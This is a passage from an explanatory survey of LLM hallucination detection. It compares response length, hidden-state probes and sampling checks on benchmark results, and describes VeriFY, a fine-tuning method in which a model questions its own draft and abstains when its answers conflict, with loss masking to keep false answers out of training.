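The number of tokens in an answer is even easier to obtain. *The Illusion of Progress* found that length did nearly as well as semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers, which tended to be longer than right ones and to vary more in length.

*HalluCXR* (2026) reports a similar result for models that interpret chest X-rays. Length predicted whether a response contained a hallucination with an AUROC of 0.78. Hallucinations appeared in 97.3% of the longest fifth of responses, compared with 34.6% of the second-shortest fifth. A classifier that used only length scored 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised that only to 0.858.

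One likely reason is that longer responses contain more claims. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a response with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with twenty has a 64% chance. Length can therefore predict that a response contains an error without showing which claim is wrong. It is also a poor reason to withhold a long response, since most of the claims may be right.

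Length was much less useful when the answers were all short. On narrowly targeted questions about the X-rays, length had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. In Villani and colleagues' tests, which mostly used short answers, CES beat length in 85% of comparisons.

### Probes and sampling on the same answers

Li and colleagues also tested probes in *OpenHalDet*, on the same answers they used for perplexity and the sampling methods. The table averages the results over all the datasets and the four models. MIND, another correctness probe, uses the model's last layer.

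| Check | Extra calls | Learns from labelled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0 | Yes | 0.75 |
| MIND | 0 | Yes | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 1 | No | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0 | No | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 5 | No | 0.66 |
| Word overlap between samples | 5 | No | 0.65 |
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | No | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | No | 0.60 |

The two probes did best and needed no extra calls, and perplexity did better than all three sampling methods in the table. The pattern was similar on seven datasets with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where MIND averaged 0.80, perplexity 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.62. Access to hidden states did not guarantee a good result, since three other methods that used them averaged 0.60 or less in the main test.

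The probes had an important advantage because, for each dataset, they learned from 60% of the labelled answers and were tested on different answers from the same dataset. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that SAPLMA would lose much of its lead on a new subject. Perplexity needs no such training, so its lead over sampling is easier to rely on.

The probes' lead also varied by task. When models had to choose and fill in calls to software tools, SAPLMA averaged 0.89 and SelfCheckGPT 0.64. On summaries, both averaged 0.63. The weaker checks may look slightly better than they are, because the benchmark reverses a check's scores on any test where it tends to rate wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. On a small test, such as one with only 33 computer programs, a check can score below chance through bad luck and then be counted as better than chance.

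*OpenHalDet* is not a good test of Kossen and colleagues' method, because the "semantic entropy probe" in its main results was trained on correctness labels instead of semantic entropy. A version trained on semantic entropy appears only in the timing experiment. It took 453 seconds per 100 answers, slightly longer than semantic entropy itself, but that total includes drawing the samples for training. Once trained, the probe scored an answer in less than a millisecond.

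### Training a model to question its own draft

Probes and token probabilities leave the model unchanged. VeriFY, the method in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trains the model to do a check similar to Chain-of-Verification within a single reply. The model drafts an answer, writes a question about it, answers that question, and then answers the original question again. It abstains if its two answers to the original question conflict.

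The training examples contain written records of such checks, called traces. To create one, the model first answers a trivia question. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, then writes a verification question, perhaps by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again, this time seeing the verification question and its answer. Gemma 3 27B judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with the answer; otherwise, it ends with an abstention.

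VeriFY teaches the model to withhold doubtful answers but not to correct them. If the model first gives G12D as the target of sotorasib, then answers G12C after the verification question, the trace ends with an abstention even though G12C is correct.

The researchers kept a trace only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second conflicted with it. This avoids teaching the model to abstain from correct answers or to confirm false ones. But it also removes every consistent error, so the training data has no examples of the model abstaining after giving the same wrong answer twice.

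### Keeping false answers out of the loss

Many of the remaining traces begin with a false answer, because training has to include examples of doubtful drafts. Ordinary training would also teach the model to write those false answers, because it adjusts the model to reduce a loss that is higher when the model gives an example's tokens low probabilities. If a trace contains the false answer "G12D", reducing the loss makes the model more likely to name G12D the next time someone asks about sotorasib.

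VeriFY's solution is to leave the false answers in the text but out of the loss. With minimal masking, the loss is

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(token),

where the sum skips every token in a false answer. The model still reads "G12D" as part of the input, so it can learn to write a verification question and abstain after such a draft. But the training no longer rewards it for producing the draft itself.

A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to and including the last false answer. If the model answers G12D, answers the verification question correctly and then gives G12V as its second answer, minimal masking leaves out only the two false answers. Span masking also leaves out the verification question and its correct answer, so the model learns only from the judgment and the abstention.

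### Fewer wrong answers, and some lost right ones

The table shows the percentages of TriviaQA questions that two models answered correctly and incorrectly. They abstained on the rest. In the second row, the untrained model answered each question several times and abstained if its answers disagreed. The third row shows the model after the researchers trained it to abstain on questions it had previously answered incorrectly.

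| Method | Gemma 2 9B, right | Gemma 2 9B, wrong | Qwen2.5 3B, right | Qwen2.5 3B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77.0 | 22.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Abstain if samples disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| Train to abstain on past errors | 64.3 | 6.9 | 33.5 | 5.7 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 46.6 | 11.0 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 13.7 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 52.2 | 19.1 |

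With minimal masking, Gemma gave less than half as many wrong answers as before, and its share of right answers fell by only 2.7 points. Sampling did almost as well, with 0.3 points fewer right answers and 1.6 points more wrong ones. For this model, the main benefit of the training is that it removes the need to draw several samples for every question.

The difference was much larger for Qwen, which withheld nearly three-quarters of its previously correct answers when sampling was used. The researchers think that small Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their samples agreed, and that a more capable judge might be necessary. VeriFY used one to create its training traces. Qwen's result may therefore be due more to the model comparing its samples poorly than to a weakness in sampling itself.

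Masking is meant to keep training from reinforcing false answers, but the results only partly support this. Five of the eight models in the study, including the two in the table, gave fewer wrong answers when trained without masking than with minimal masking. All eight gave more right answers with minimal masking. Its most consistent effect was to make the models abstain less on questions they could answer, which is useful only if the extra right answers are worth the extra errors.

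### The work that remains

VeriFY requires a lot of preparation. The researchers started with 87,622 trivia questions with known answers and used two other models to judge the answers to the verification questions. They then had to retrain each model that would use VeriFY.

Traces from one model may not suit another. Gemma 2 9B abstained on 16.0% of questions after training on its own traces and 16.8% after training on traces from the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but only 1.5% after training on traces from Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma 2 2B abstained on 28.1% of questions after training on its own traces, but only 4.3% after training on traces from Gemma 2 9B. A larger model's traces probably contain too few examples of questions that only the smaller model gets wrong.

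The trained model also still needs extra computation to check each answer. VeriFY takes one call, but the model writes the whole trace before its final reply. Suppose the draft, the verification question, its answer, the second answer and the final reply take 20 tokens each, and the judgment takes 10. The model then writes 110 tokens instead of 20. That is about half as many as an answer and ten samples would take. The user may still wait longer, because the model has to write the trace in order, while a system can draw samples in parallel.

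Unlike in factored verification, the draft also stays in the input while the model answers the verification question, so the model can still copy its own mistake.
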